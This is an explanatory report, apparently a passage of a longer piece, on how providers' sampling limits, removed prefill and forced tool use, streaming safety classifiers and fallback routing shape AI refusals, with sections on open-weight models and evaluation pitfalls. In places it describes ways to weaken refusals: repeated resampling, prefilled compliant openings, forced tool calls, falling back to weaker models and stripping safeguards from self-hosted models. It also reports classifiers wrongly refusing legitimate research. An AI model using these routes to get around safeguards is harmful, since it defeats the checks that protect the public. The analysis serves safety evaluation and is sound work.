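| Haiku 5.5 | October | Can cause an error |
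| Fable 5.2 | November | Error for some values |

AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the limits for an earlier Fable model on Amazon's cloud service. Temperature must be 1 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99. Choices within this narrow range could still affect rare harmful outputs, because a top-p of 0.99 can remove a compliant opening that has a probability of 0.1%. But Fable 5's reasoning mode is always on, so whether it refuses probably depends on much more than the first word of its answer.

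If the temperature is fixed, a customer can't lower it to make likely refusals more reliable or raise it to weaken them. The customer can still ask again, though, and repeated attempts may eventually produce a compliant answer unless something other than the model's own refusals stops them.

OpenAI has imposed a similar limit on at least one model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 with GPT-5 nano got an error saying that the model supports only the default of 1. Another user tested a chat version of GPT-5 and found that it accepted temperature, top-p, and frequency and presence penalties. The limit therefore varied within one generation of models, and these reports don't show which settings GPT-6.2 Astra accepts. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises developers to list their sampling settings before switching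 models, which suggests that those settings may need attention.

Google has allowed greedy decoding on at least one Gemini model. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model is several generations old, so the example is weak evidence that Gemini 4 allows it too.

Anthropic recommends guiding Opus 5 through prompts, and says that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. That fits the experiments in which rounding errors changed greedy answers. It is a reason not to miss the setting, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed it. Anthropic doesn't present the removal as a safety measure either. On the OpenAI forum, a user complained that OpenAI gives no justification for its limit, and others guessed that adjusting randomness makes less sense for a model that reasons before answering.

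### Prefilled openings and forced tool calls

Anthropic has also withdrawn two other controls that can affect refusals. One is prefill, which lets the customer write the first words of the model's answer. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject it, as do Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the first few words of an answer could largely determine whether the rest was harmful. Without prefill, customers can't supply either a compliant opening or a refusal.

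Anthropic lists several uses of prefill, including avoiding unwanted refusals, fixing the output format and continuing an interrupted answer. The company now suggests that customers who used prefill to avoid refusals put clear instructions in the user's message instead.

The other control is forced tool use, which requires the model to answer by calling a piece of software, such as a weather service. As with the clinic app that accepts only digits, the model can't decline in ordinary text. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool use, while Haiku 5.5 still accepts it. On the models that reject it, a customer can still require every tool call to follow a strict format, but the model may answer in text without making a call. The model can therefore refuse, although Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason for the change.

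### Classifiers that can end an answer

Providers can also control an answer by checking its content. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs safety classifiers on the request and on the answer as the model writes it. If a classifier flags the content, the API stops the answer and returns a refusal signal. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company has used classifiers on answers in progress since its Claude 4 models.

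Unlike temperature and top-p, which change the token probabilities, a classifier that stops an answer evaluates the meaning of the text. It can therefore help even when the harmful answer is the most likely one.

When a model's own refusal depends on random sampling, the model may comply if the same request is sent again. After a classifier refusal, however, Anthropic warns that resending the request to the same model usually brings another refusal. This makes sense if the classifier flagged the request, which hasn't changed. If it flagged the answer, the result should depend more on what the model writes each time.

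Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of classifier refusal. The table's third column shows whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output. The last column shows whether Sonnet 5.5 can automatically pass the refused request to the older Sonnet 5, if the customer has enabled that option.

| Category | What the request could do | Charged | Retried on Sonnet 5 |
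|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help create malware or other means of attack | No | Yes |
| bio | Reveal dangerous laboratory methods | Yes | No |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes | No |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No | No |

Some of these refusals serve purposes other than public safety. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms restrict help with competing models. Anyone using a count of refusal signals to measure prevented harm therefore needs to separate the categories first.

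The charges roughly indicate where the classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic charges for early refusals in the three categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. Error rates in those categories could still be high, since a category with few requests could have few false positives even if its classifier is often wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work, including legitimate security and biology research, can trigger four of the five categories. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this model refuses "materially" more often than earlier Claude models, and advises customers to treat refusals as a primary response path.

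Anthropic gives a safety reason for charging for refused requests, which is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a refused request of 500 tokens costs only 0.4 cents, so a million attempts would cost about $4,000. Refused requests also count toward the customer's rate limit. Anthropic can also restrict or ban customers. Since October 2026, a company that resells access can identify its own users, so Anthropic can ban one user instead of the whole company.

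### What happens after a classifier refuses

The refusal signal is a field called "stop_reason", separate from the text of the answer. Software can therefore detect it without looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a strict output format can't block it. But the model's own refusals are ordinary text, so the clinic app could still force the model to give a drug dose if no classifier flagged it.

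A refusal also counts as a successful response, so an operator who monitors only errors won't notice a rise in refusals, and refused requests in a batch appear as successes. If the classifier interrupts an answer partway through, Anthropic tells customers to discard the text they have already received, but an app that displays text as it arrives will already have shown some of it.

Customers can have the API send a refused request to another model. They can name up to three alternatives or let Anthropic choose one by category. Anthropic sets safeguards according to each model's capability, so a less capable model may answer a request that Fable 5 declines. If every model in the chain declines, the customer receives a refusal, which avoids the danger of unlimited retries.

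The handover depends on how the API returns the answer. If the API sends the whole answer at once, the second model starts from scratch. If it streams the text as the first model writes it, the second model continues from the partial answer. Continuing from partial text could weaken the second model's refusals, since models that have begun a harmful answer tend to continue it. But the partial text may be harmless, and Anthropic's documentation gives no harm rates for either kind of handover.

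### Open-weight models

A provider can enforce these limits only while it controls the computers that run the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and can choose the temperature, truncation, penalties and output format regardless of the settings the developer recommends.

The same person can also leave out any safeguard that isn't part of the weights. Refusal-gated decoding, a guide model and a filter on finished answers are separate steps in the program, so removing them doesn't require retraining. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add these safeguards for its own customers, but they don't protect people who use another copy.

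Safety training is stored in a model's weights, so an unmodified copy keeps it under any decoding settings, although further training can undo it. An operator of an open-weight model who wants a safer system can also use guided decoding and other methods that customers of a closed model usually can't.

This freedom also explains why so much of the evidence about decoding comes from open models. An outside researcher can't repeat Larsen's comparison of four temperatures on Sonnet 5.5, because the API rejects three of them. Only the provider could measure how a lower temperature would affect Sonnet's refusals. But a fixed setting gives outside testers fewer combinations to cover, and their results at the default apply to every customer of that API.

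### Decoding details in safety results

Developers often publish safety results in a system card or model card, a report that accompanies a new model. To interpret a harm rate, readers need to know the temperature, the truncation settings and the number of answers per prompt. A test with one greedy answer per prompt could miss most of the prompts that sometimes produce harm at T = 1, the only temperature that many customers can use. Readers also need the judge's settings, because some of the flips in Larsen's experiment came from a judge running at T = 1.

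For a hosted model, the report also needs to specify whether the classifiers were on. The harm rate without them reflects the model's safety training, while the rate with them is closer to what customers would experience. A reader given only one rate could mistake it for the other.

The way a tester connects to the model can also change the result. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who requested T = 0 and then T = 1 through OpenRouter would get answers at the same setting both times, and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

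Automatic retries can cause a similar mistake. After a refusal moves a conversation to another model, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. A researcher who repeatedly samples the conversation with automatic retries on could test the wrong model. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so recording it would reveal the problem.

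The scoring method also has to recognise the refusal signal. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the answer is empty, so keyword matching that looks for refusal phrases would record the successful block as harm.
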